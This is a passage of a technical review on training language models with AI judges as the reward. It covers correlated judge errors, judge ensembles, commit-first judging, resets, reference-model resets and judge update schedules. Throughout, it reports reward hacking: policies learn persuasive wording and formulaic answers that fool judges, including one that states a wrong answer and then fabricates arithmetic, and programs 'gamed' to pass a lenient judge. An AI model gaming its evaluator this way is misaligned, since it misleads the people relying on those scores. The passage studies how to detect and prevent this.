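The same model explains why judges all accept the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent. In an invented example, half the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts these 90% of the time. The other half look weak, and each judge accepts these 30% of the time. Each judge therefore accepts 60% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.6³ = 22% of wrong answers, but they actually accept 38%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³. The judges decide independently on any given answer, but their errors are correlated because the same answers look plausible to all of them.

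The proof doesn't cover a rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, because such a rule can lower an answer's score when only one judge accepts it. The conclusion still applies, though, because there is no disagreement to penalise when every judge accepts a wrong answer.

The assumptions about the judges are easier to question, including the one that all judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Wang tested this indirectly by giving Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had deceived Qwen judges of three sizes. The measure was the rise in Llama's false-positive rate, as a share of the gap between its original rate and 100%. The result for answers that had deceived the smallest judge was 5% in one case and −18% in another, where Llama accepted fewer of them than of ordinary wrong answers. The results for the two larger Qwen judges ranged from 7% to 36%, although some of the answers counted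 as deceiving the largest judge were correct and the marking program had misread them. Zhou saw broader transfer, so the common signal is probably real but weaker in some settings than the proof assumes. In those settings, a judge from another family can still block some errors.

The proof also holds only if every acceptance probability approaches 1, which may not happen within a training run. In Wang's experiment, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 47% to 54% of wrong answers late in training, while the other judges accepted 76% to 99%. Size alone did not explain the difference, since Llama and OLMo judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters were much easier to deceive. If one judge's false positive rate stays below a fixed limit, an ensemble that uses the minimum rule stays below that limit too, whatever the other judges accept.

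### When the ensemble supplies the reward

In the tests above, Zhou's three judges scored answers from a policy trained on only one of them. Zhou then used the lowest of the three scores as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the ensemble's discrimination fell from 36 points to 6, while accuracy did not change. A Qwen3-14B judge that was not used in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% before training to 85%.

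The minimum rule itmay have contributed to this. Because it uses the lowest of the three judges' scores, training stopped rewarding wrong answers that fooled only one or two judges and reinforced only those that all three accepted. Such answers are likely to persuade a fourth judge as well.

The four-evaluator ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* raised accuracy before it failed. Each evaluator was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to "Yes". This gives a sceptical evaluator more weight than a plain average does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. The policy still found wording that most of the evaluators endorsed.

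Unlike Zhou's experiment, this one produced early gains. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, could reason step by step, and training on its own verdicts alone raised its accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that the solutions became formulaic only when training continued far beyond that point, with the policy repeating its final answer or stating that no other conclusion was logical. In one example, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The policy gave the answer as $12 before doing any working, misstated the order's total as $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". Judges can evidently guide a capable policy for a while, but a developer without an answer key will have trouble knowing when to stop training.

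The weakness also appears outside mathematics, even when the judge is much stronger than the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on tasks without an answer key. With enough training, Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled the much stronger gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

### Having the judge answer first

Zhou attributes the shared errors to the judges being candidate-conditioned. Each judge reads a proposed answer and then assesses it, so a fluent argument can lead it to the wrong verdict. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain did not help much, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training.

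The remedy that worked was to make the judge write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing it with the candidate answer, which it could still see. The verdict then depended on whether the two answers matched. On the same 128 test questions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. For a Llama-3.1-8B judge, discrimination rose from 8 points to 91.

Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently reaches the same wrong answer or is influenced by the one it is shown. If the judge's answer does not depend on the one it is shown, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's error rate, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that limit, so the earlier instruction cannot have produced independent solutions. The 1.2% rate is well below the limit because two wrong answers seldom match when any whole number is possible. Strictly, the limit depends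 on the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy gets wrong. These may be harder than average, so a developer who relies on the judge's overall accuracy could underestimate the limit.

Zhou also used the method as a training reward, in a stricter form that hid the candidate answer from the judge completely. Across three runs, none of about 380 wrong answers passed (the 95% interval for the pass rate had an upper bound of 1.0%). Errors were no longer rewarded, but accuracy stayed flat, so the policy had not learned to solve more problems.

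In the Gemma experiment, the method kept false positives near 0.5% in three runs. This is weaker evidence of prevention than it seems, because one of the three seeds showed no inflation under the ordinary judge either. The solving judge was also a different model, Qwen3-4B, and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

Having a judge commit to its own answer first helps only when the judge can do the task. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then measured the gap between how often the judges accepted the chosen programs and how often those programs passed hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own program first, the gap fell from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

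In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same split within a single judge. For each of four small tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run over 12 rounds, with each round building on the best two programs so far. Half of each program's score came from tests visible during the search, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

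| Task and judging method | Programs gamed, first run | Programs gamed, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, ordinary judge | 90 of 96 | 93 of 96 |
| Merging intervals, judge answers first | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations, ordinary judge | 37 of 96 | 41 of 96 |
| Reading durations, judge answers first | 50 of 96 | 75 of 96 |

The judge's recorded solution was correct on the interval task, but on the duration task it accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. One run on the duration task ended with programs that passed exactly the same share of tests, yet the evaluator gave them an average score of 0.99. The other two tasks were too easy to show any gaming.

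Gozel proposes having the judge solve each task several times and running its solutions against tests it has not seen, a check that takes few resources. The frontier judge failed all three attempts at the duration task, which fits the judging failure there. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect judging result on that task may have depended on luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 gamed programs out of 96. The study is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

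The judge's errors must also be independent of the policy's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because both sometimes chose the same wrong option. Such matches are much more likely with a handful of options than with whole-number answers. Zhou used the same model as policy and judge, which would normally be a concern, but only the judge had room to reason. Their mistakes may overlap more when both reason at length. The majority votes that Tan and colleagues studied are an extreme case, because the policy's answers are checked only against each other.

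The method also needs answers that a program or a judge can check against each other. Final numbers are easy to compare, and tests can show whether two programs behave alike on chosen inputs. Two good essays may have almost nothing in common, so a judge that wrote its own essay first would learn little from a mismatch. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a marking scheme or a set of executable tests instead, but did not try either.

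## Resetting the judge or the policy at intervals

Having the judge answer first works only on tasks where a program or a judge can compare two answers. Resets do not have this restriction, because they change the models' weights, not the scoring method. Whether a reset stops errors from building up depends on whether the errors are in the judge's weights, the policy's weights or the training data.

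### What each reset erases and keeps

| Procedure | Error it erases | Learning it discards | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the judge to its starting checkpoint | Shifts in the judge's standard, such as growing leniency | Everything the judge has learned about newer answers | The judge's original blind spots and the policy's exploits |
| Train a fresh judge on accumulated data | Errors that exist only in the old judge's weights | Little, if the data covers every earlier round | Wrong labels in the data and the policy's exploits |
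| Restore the policy | Exploits the policy has learned | Real improvements since the start | The judge's flaws, which the policy may find again |
| Interpolate the policy back towards its start | Part of the exploits | Part of the real improvements | The rest of both, and the judge's flaws |

In the meta-rewarding loop of Wu and colleagues, restoring the first judge would have undone the leniency the judge later developed, but also its improved agreement with GPT-4.

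A fresh judge can learn to reject answers that the old judge wrongly accepted if its training labels come from people or an answer key. If the labels come from the old judge, the new one learns the same mistakes, even though it shares none of the old judge's training.

Interpolation averages the policy's weights before and after a round of training:

next start = previous start + η × (trained policy − previous start)

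With η = 0 the policy restarts completely, and with η = 1 it continues from where it stopped. For values in between, each new start keeps a fraction η of the weight changes accumulated over earlier rounds, so interpolation slows the build-up of exploits but doesn't stop it. A network's behaviour does not vary in proportion to its weights, so halving the change in weights may not halve the change in behaviour.

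### One cycle with a restored judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that end with a confident summary but only 40% of other wrong answers. At the start, 10% of the policy's wrong answers end with such a summary, so the judge's false-positive rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%. Training rewards these summaries until 80% of wrong answers have one, and the false-positive rate rises to 80%.

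The developer then retrains the judge on human labels for the policy's latest answers. Most of the wrong answers in this data end with a summary, so the judge learns to reject wrong answers of this kind and now accepts only 30% of them. The data contains few wrong answers without a summary, and the judge becomes worse at spotting those, accepting 70%. A fresh judge trained on answers from both stages accepts 30% of wrong answers with a summary and 40% of those without. The table gives these false-positive rates. All the figures are invented.

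| Judge | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 80% |
| Retrained on the latest answers only | 66% | 38% |
| Fresh, trained on answers from both stages | 39% | 32% |

Retraining the judge lowers the trained policy's false-positive rate from 80% to 38%. If the developer then restores the original judge, the rate returns to 80% before the policy takes another training step, because the original judge still has its blind spot and the policy already writes answers that exploit it.

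Restoring both models lowers the rate to 45% but also recreates the conditions that led to 80%. Restoring only the policy gives 66%, because the retrained judge then scores mostly plain wrong answers. The fresh judge does best with either policy because its training data includes both kinds of wrong answer.

Restoring the policy can delay an exploit's return for longer when the exploit is rare, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If the restored policy used an exploit once in 10,000 answers, a run that sampled 1,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. The summary habit appears in a tenth of the starting policy's wrong answers, so it would probably return quickly.

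### Resets in earlier reinforcement learning

The case for resets comes partly from work on agents that learn to play games or control simulated bodies. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such agents can overfit their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later experience, a problem they called the primacy bias.

In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged body collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps. In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first one's stored experience learned quickly. The stored experience was therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was in the first agent's weights.

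"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes reinitialising the last few layers of the network at intervals, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised the average of the middle half of results from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, the same measure rose from 501 to 656 with one algorithm and from 569 to 762 with another. Erasing the stored experience at each reset made performance much worse.

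The games and simulators supplied the rewards in these experiments, so the stored experience was sound. In an AI-feedback loop, the stored scores come from the judge, so a reset model that trains on them could relearn the errors that the reset removed.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually trains only on the policy's current answers and keeps no store of old ones. Restoring the starting policy can therefore cause a large drop in performance. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, tried to soften the drop by keeping a running average of the policy's weights. After each update they computed

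average ← (1 − η) × policy + η × average

with η close to 1. At each reset, the policy took the weights of the average, and the average returned to the starting model. They left the value function, a component that predicts the reward an answer will earn, unchanged.

The researchers first tested the method on a translation task. One model translated French into English, a second translated the English into German, and training rewarded only the German. The English translator could then drift into poor English that the German translator had learned to use. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and averaged the scores over five runs.

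| Method | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept most of the gain in German without the loss in English. This translation task resembles judge drift more closely than most tasks do, because both translators kept changing. However, the German translator trained on real German sentences, which gave the loop an external anchor.

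In another test, GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. Resetting to the starting model worked better than resetting to the running average when the reward was high, and worse when it was low. Elastic Reset gave a better trade-off than either, although its final sentiment score of 0.611 was within the margin of error of the standard method's 0.596.

In the largest test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on users' votes. Ordinary training reduced the share of programming problems that the model solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%, whereas Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0%. Reward rose slightly more with resets (0.96) than without (0.81). They caution that they scored the policies with the same kind of reward model they had trained against, which could hide overoptimisation. The programming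 test shows that resets preserved an existing skill, but not that the judge's scores still tracked answer quality.

### Four rounds with a new judge each time

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold scorer to track true quality while they retrained the judge. Each round of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects new preferences on the latest policy's answers, trains a new reward model on those preferences and then trains the policy again.

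The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new judge on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen prompts. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but used only four for the one that combined the latest data, the latest judge and a restarted policy.

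After one round, the results matched the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. The gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). With a restarted policy and a judge retrained on new labels, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at large divergences.

The researchers varied the data, the combination of judges and the policy's starting point. The choice of data mattered a great deal. They trained each new judge on the latest round's labels, on all the labels so far, or on a sample drawn from every round but no larger in total than one round's data. Using all the labels gave the highest gold scores, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did only slightly better than using the latest labels.

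This comparison suggests that the number of labels mattered more than the mixture. By the fourth round, the pooled judge had trained on about 4,000 labelled pairs, and the sampled judge on about 1,000 drawn from the same four rounds. If covering old and new answers had been enough, sampling should have come closer to pooling. Wolf and colleagues point out that earlier work also found reward models harder to overoptimise when they were trained on more data. Training the judge takes more compute with every round, and none of the choices of data that required less compute matched the full pool.

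Reusing old judges helped less. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy on the mean score of all the judges so far, on their minimum score, or on a single judge made by averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter judges, the mean gave no clear gain over the latest judge alone, and weight averaging made a noticeable difference only at intermediate distances. They consider the result for the mean consistent with that of Coste and colleagues, who had trained for a single round. Ramé and colleagues had found a larger benefit from weight averaging, but their judges had all been trained on answers from a similar source, whereas each of Wolf and colleagues' judges was trained on a different policy's answers. An ensemble of judges from successive rounds also includes the first judge, whose blind spots the policy exploited in the first round.

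With larger judges (160 million parameters), however, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from pooling all the data. Old judges may therefore be more useful when each one is reasonably accurate, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In each round, the researchers either restarted the policy from its original checkpoint, continued from the latest policy, or interpolated between the two. Restarting was the most robust option. When they sampled the judge's data from all rounds, the restarted policy improved in each round. With the same kind of data, a policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had also become less varied, which left reinforcement learning fewer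 alternatives to reward.

A new judge was therefore not enough to repair a policy that had already learned to exploit an old one. Interpolation steadily improved the average gold score, but it did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation. It worked better with the larger judge. Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it might match restarting, but they did not test this.

Restarting leaves the final policy with less training. After four rounds, the policy had taken 24,000 training steps in total, but the final version had taken only the last 6,000. The earlier steps affected it only through the answers they produced and the labels on those answers. A policy that restarts each time also cannot build on a skill that takes longer than one round to learn.

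Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. The gap between the judge's average score and the average gold score narrowed over the rounds, but the full distributions of the two scores still diverged as the policy moved far from its start.

It is unclear whether more rounds would close the gap completely. Wolf and colleagues call a judge stable if training a policy against it and then retraining the judge on that policy's answers produces the same judge. Existing theory guarantees steady progress towards a stable judge under certain conditions, including that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, so the theory offers no guarantee here.

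The study does not test judge resets on their own. Every new judge started from the same base model and trained on fresh gold labels, and no comparison group kept training the previous judge or went back to the first judge as the only scorer. The experiment can show the effects of restarting the policy and pooling the data, but not whether a fresh judge does better than an updated one. The labels also came from outside the loop. If the loop labelled its own data, pooling several rounds would also preserve the judge's old mistakes.

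### Moving the reference model

In long training runs, developers sometimes reset only the reference model in the KL penalty. They replace it with a copy of the current policy, so the penalty drops to zero and then measures distance from the new position. The judge and the policy keep everything they have learned. This matters only when training includes a KL penalty, which many current recipes for reasoning models omit, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

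In theory, moving the reference weakens the penalty. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The best possible policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the reference and r is the judge's score. If this policy becomes the new reference and training again reaches its optimum, the exponent doubles to 2r(y)/β. After i such stages it is i × r(y)/β, the same as a single stage with the smaller coefficient β/i. With β = 1, for example, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it after one stage, and about 20 times as likely after three. Any overrating by the judge has a growing effect in the same way.

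In the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reference resets to keep training going. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following tasks, and used programs to check the answers. As the policy moved away from its reference, the penalty for doing so began to dominate training and the updates became smaller. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and cleared the optimiser's state (the running statistics that set the size of each update) at the same time.

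Extending the first of eight training stages caused a sharp fall in scores on competitive programming problems. After a reset, training continued with the same settings and validation scores rose again. The final model scored 14.7% higher than the starting model on mathematics and 13.9% higher on programming. It is unclear how much the resets contributed to these gains, because later stages also changed the training data, the reward and the number of answers per problem. The validation set that guided the resets also included parts of the final benchmarks, which may have somewhat inflated the measured gains.

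Programs checked the answers, so the model had little opportunity to exploit a judge's opinion. One failure did resemble reward hacking. In the third stage, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and the researchers added a penalty for unfinished answers to the reward. Their resets show that a stalled run can resume, but give no direct evidence about judge drift.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested reference resets with an imperfect judge. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a fixed reward model that had learned from an 8-billion-parameter gold scorer's labels. The table shows how often the gold scorer preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

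| Policy | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped considerably in three of the four cases. If they worked only by weakening the penalty, choosing a smaller β from the start should have had the same effect. The researchers tried a range of β values with the smaller Pythia model, and none worked as well as the resets.

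One proposed explanation is that resets guide the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its weights hardly alter the reward. At a sharp peak, the judge may give very different scores to nearly identical answers. Suppose two similar answers score two points apart. In the standard model of preferences, that gap implies an 88% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. If their true quality differs by at most half a point, the real chance is no more than 62%, so the judge is overconfident about this pair. A policy that avoids sharp peaks should encounter fewer such errors.

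Measurements from the smaller Pythia model fit this account. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the region around the policy became flatter, and the fixed judge became better at predicting the gold scorer's preferences between the policy's answers, which partly reversed the judge drift. This took many extra training steps because the improvement came only after the reward had stopped rising.

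The benefit was less consistent on a broader set of instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final answers. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, resets raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% with 1.5 billion parameters and from 52.8% to 49.2% with 3 billion. Penalising steep gradients directly, with no KL penalty, did better than both at every size. Adding resets to standard DPO made little difference on the summary task, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

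Ackermann and colleagues note that a judge's scores can still be wrong in a flat region. Their theory covers judges that score similar answers very differently, but a judge can also overrate a whole family of answers by about the same amount. The judges in Zhou's experiments seem closer to this second case, since they accepted most wrong answers that looked plausible. A reference reset would not push the policy away from those answers, and the weaker penalty could let it produce more of them.

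## How often to update the judge relative to the policy

Resets change a model abruptly at a few points in training, but developers can also control how quickly the judge changes throughout a run. Sarr's essay proposed updating the judge more slowly than the policy. Other researchers recommend the opposite, because a judge that falls behind the policy has to score kinds of answer it never learned to assess.

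### Three ways to slow a judge

The simplest schedule is to update the judge once every k policy steps. The judge stays frozen between updates, so the policy trains against a stable standard that can be up to k steps out of date.

A developer can also update both models at every step but give the judge a smaller learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes its weights. The ratio between the two learning rates is only a rough guide to how fast the judge changes relative to the policy, because the two models learn from different data towards different goals.

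A moving-average judge uses the kind of running average that Elastic Reset keeps for the policy. After each training step,

judge = α × previous judge + (1 − α) × latest weights

where α is slightly below 1. The latest weights come from a judge in training or, if one model both answers and judges, from the policy itself. After n updates, the judge's original weights still make up a share αⁿ of the average. This share falls to half after ln 0.5 / ln α updates, which is the half-life of the average.

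| α | Half-life, in updates | Lag behind a steadily changing model, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 9,999 |

The last column applies when the latest weights keep moving in one direction at a constant speed. The average eventually moves at the same speed, α/(1 − α) updates behind. A moving average smooths out changes that soon reverse, but it only delays lasting ones. If training keeps pushing the judge towards leniency, the averaged judge eventually becomes lenient too.

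Whether a half-life is long depends on the length of the run. After 200 updates with α = 0.999, the starting weights still make up 82% of the average, so the judge has changed little.

### What a slower judge gains and loses

A judge that is updated often can copy the policy's errors and then reward them, as in Sarr's example of a growing bias towards long answers. Updating it less often interrupts this cycle because the judge keeps its earlier standard for longer, but it then also takes longer to learn what is wrong with the policy's newer answers.

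A small invented model shows how the balance depends on the labels. Let h be the amount of padding in the policy's answers and j the credit that the judge gives for padding. At each step, the policy adds padding in proportion to this credit, and the judge moves a fraction η of the way towards a target:

new h = h + 0.01 × j

new j = j + η × (target − j)

The target is h if the loop labels its own data, because the answers it marks as good contain more padding as h grows. If people who dislike padding label the answers instead, the target is −h, because they object more strongly as padding grows. For a moving-average judge, η corresponds to 1 − α.

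| η | Loop's own labels: padding doubles in | Outside labels: padding halves in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.01 | 112 steps | 139 steps |
| 0.001 | 257 steps | 1,400 steps |

When the judge is trained on the loop's own labels, padding grows however slowly the judge is updated. Updating it a thousand times more slowly reduces the growth rate less than fourfold. Freezing the judge would stop the growth from compounding, but the policy would still add padding at every step as long as the judge rewarded it.

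With outside labels, the same slowdown makes the correction take about 20 times as long. At the two slower settings, the answers also swing between too much padding and too little. For those settings, the table gives how long the swings take to halve.

The model assumes that the loop's own labels contain only its bias. Real loops can also produce labels that are better than the judge's current standard, and a judge that updates slowly then misses the improvement.

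### A teacher that follows the policy slowly

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a moving average in a training loop that had no answer key. The policy and a second model, the teacher, each answered every mathematics question eight times. The teacher's most common answer became the label, and each policy answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise.

The teacher serves as the judge, but it does not read the policy's solutions or write verdicts. Persuasive wording therefore cannot mislead it, so the experiment cannot show whether a moving average would protect a prompted judge from such wording. The risk in this setup is that the teacher's most common answer is wrong.

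The teacher's weights were a moving average of the policy's. The researchers raised α, the fraction of the teacher's weights kept at each update, from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so the teacher followed the policy fairly quickly at first and then more slowly. The runs lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH (7,500 training questions) and 300 to 330 steps on DAPO-14k (about 14,100). The paper's formula ends at exactly 1 instead of 0.9999, which would make almost no difference over runs this short. With one teacher update per step, the starting weights would still make up just over a fifth of the teacher after 300 steps.

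Zhang and colleagues compared this method with three others that take their reward directly from the current policy:

- Self-certainty rewards the policy for assigning high probability to a few possible next words instead of spreading it evenly.
- Entropy minimisation also rewards confidence, using a different measure.
- Majority voting rewards agreement with the current policy's own vote, as in the work of Tan and colleagues.

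All three collapsed with both training sets, as measured on 5,000 separate MATH questions. The policy trained to minimise entropy repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit. The policy trained on its own majority vote learned to agree with itself. In one example, it correctly worked out that the answer was 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

When the current policy's majority vote sets the labels, a policy that always answers 0 gets full reward. A slowly updated teacher keeps voting for other answers for a while, so always answering 0 earns nothing until the teacher does it too. The policy trained on the slow teacher's labels did not collapse on either training set. Those labels became steadily more accurate, whereas the accuracy of the current policy's majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

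Results from another version of the method, which had no delay, suggest that the delay mattered. That version had the current policy answer a question and a paraphrase of it, and used the vote on each to label the answers to the other. Training remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

### A teacher that never updates

Zhang and colleagues found that a frozen teacher did worse than a slowly updated one. This suggests that slowness was not the only benefit, because otherwise the frozen teacher should have done best. The table averages the scores they report on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24.

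| Policy and training questions | Current policy's vote | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8% | 39.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 35.0% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

The slowly updated teacher beat the frozen one by 1.3 to 2.8 points and the current policy's vote by 1.7 to 4.0 points, so an intermediate speed worked better than either extreme. The frozen teacher's labels hardly became more accurate during training, which kept the policy from benefiting from its own progress.

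The comparison has some weaknesses. The teacher also served as the reference model in the KL penalty, so freezing it both made the labels stale and held the policy closer to its starting point. Part of the slow teacher's advantage may come from the moving reference, which Ackermann and colleagues found can help even when the judge is fixed. But the KL coefficient was only 0.001, so this effect may have been small. The scores for majority voting also look too high for a collapsed policy. They probably come from earlier checkpoints, which would make the method look safer in the table than it was in training.

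The results for single benchmarks are less even than the averages. After training on DAPO-14k, the Qwen3-8B policy with the slow teacher scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% for the policy trained on the answer key. It trailed the answer key on the other three benchmarks:

| Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k | Slow teacher | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 87.2% |
| MATH500 | 80.6% | 86.6% |
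| AMC | 54.4% | 61.8% |
| AIME24 | 16.4% | 24.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough that training without an answer key can bring out skills the model already has. On harder problems, a vote can reward the correct answer only if the teacher gives it more often than any other.

The slow teacher also scored lower than some of the simpler methods. Self-certainty scored 82.0% on MATH500 in the same setting. When the Qwen3-8B policy trained on MATH instead, all three simpler methods beat the slow teacher on AIME24 by about a point. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the slow teacher reduced its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 44.8% to 37.5%. With the three simpler methods, the model scored between 42.8% and 43.4%.

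The experiment gives fairly good evidence that delay can prevent a quick collapse, but less evidence about long runs. By the end, α was so close to 1 that the teacher had almost stopped changing, and no run lasted long enough to show whether a teacher that kept following the policy would eventually adopt its errors.

### The case for a judge that keeps up

Two-timescale theory describes pairs of systems that learn from each other at very different speeds. If the judge learns much faster than the policy, it can come close to the best standard for the policy's current answers before those answers change much. If the policy learns faster, the judge is always adapting to answers the policy no longer gives.

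Generative adversarial networks are a common application of the theory. One network generates images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. If the discriminator falls behind, it gives the generator poor guidance. But the discriminator trains on real photographs, so learning faster means learning from outside evidence faster. The theory therefore does not imply that a judge should learn quickly from its own verdicts.

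*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, uses a bilevel optimisation problem to express the same preference and argue that the judge must follow the policy. The inner problem finds the best judge for the current policy, and the outer problem improves the policy against that judge.

Moving a small amount of probability from answer B to answer A changes the policy's expected score in proportion to A's score minus B's, so if both answers receive the same score, training favours neither. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike and nearly all of them meet broad criteria such as clarity. A judge that still relies on those criteria then gives them similar scores.

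In the DynamicRubric method, the policy and a criteria-writing model both start from Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The criteria writer reads all eight and writes yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier checks every answer against every criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Because the criteria depend on the answers, the standard changes with the policy even when the criteria writer is not updated.

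The researchers trained the criteria writer on two rewards. The first encourages criteria that separate the current answers. A criterion met by a share p of the answers earns p × (1 − p), which is highest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. Swapping every "yes" and "no" leaves this reward unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether a criterion favours better or worse answers. The second reward therefore compares the scores that the criteria give to seven existing answers with their ranking in a published data set. This ranking is an external anchor, but it doesn't cover the answers the policy is writing now.

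Each round trains the criteria writer first and the policy second. The criteria writer's learning rate is five times the policy's, but the two models train in separate stages, so the ratio is a poor measure of their relative pace.

### Fresh criteria against stale ones

To test whether the judge benefits from training on current answers, the researchers ran one full round, then continued training the criteria writer on answers from either the original policy or the improved one. Training on the newer answers produced a better judge, while further training on the old ones sometimes made the judge worse. Both versions received additional training, so the difference supports the claim that the judge needs current answers.

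They then trained the improved policy with either the criteria writer from the first round or the one updated on the newer answers. The updated version led to larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. This comparison is less clear because the updated criteria writer had also trained for longer. Training the policy with the version that had continued training on old answers would have separated the effect of newer data from that of more training. Two rounds are also too few to show whether a judge updated alongside the policy stays accurate over a long training run.

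A separate test removed each of the criteria writer's rewards in turn. The table shows the criteria writer's average accuracy on six benchmarks of human or model preferences. The figure before training is the average of the scores that *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports for the untrained model.

| Training of the criteria writer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
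| Reward for matching outside rankings only | 52.7% |
| Reward for separating current answers only | 56.9% |
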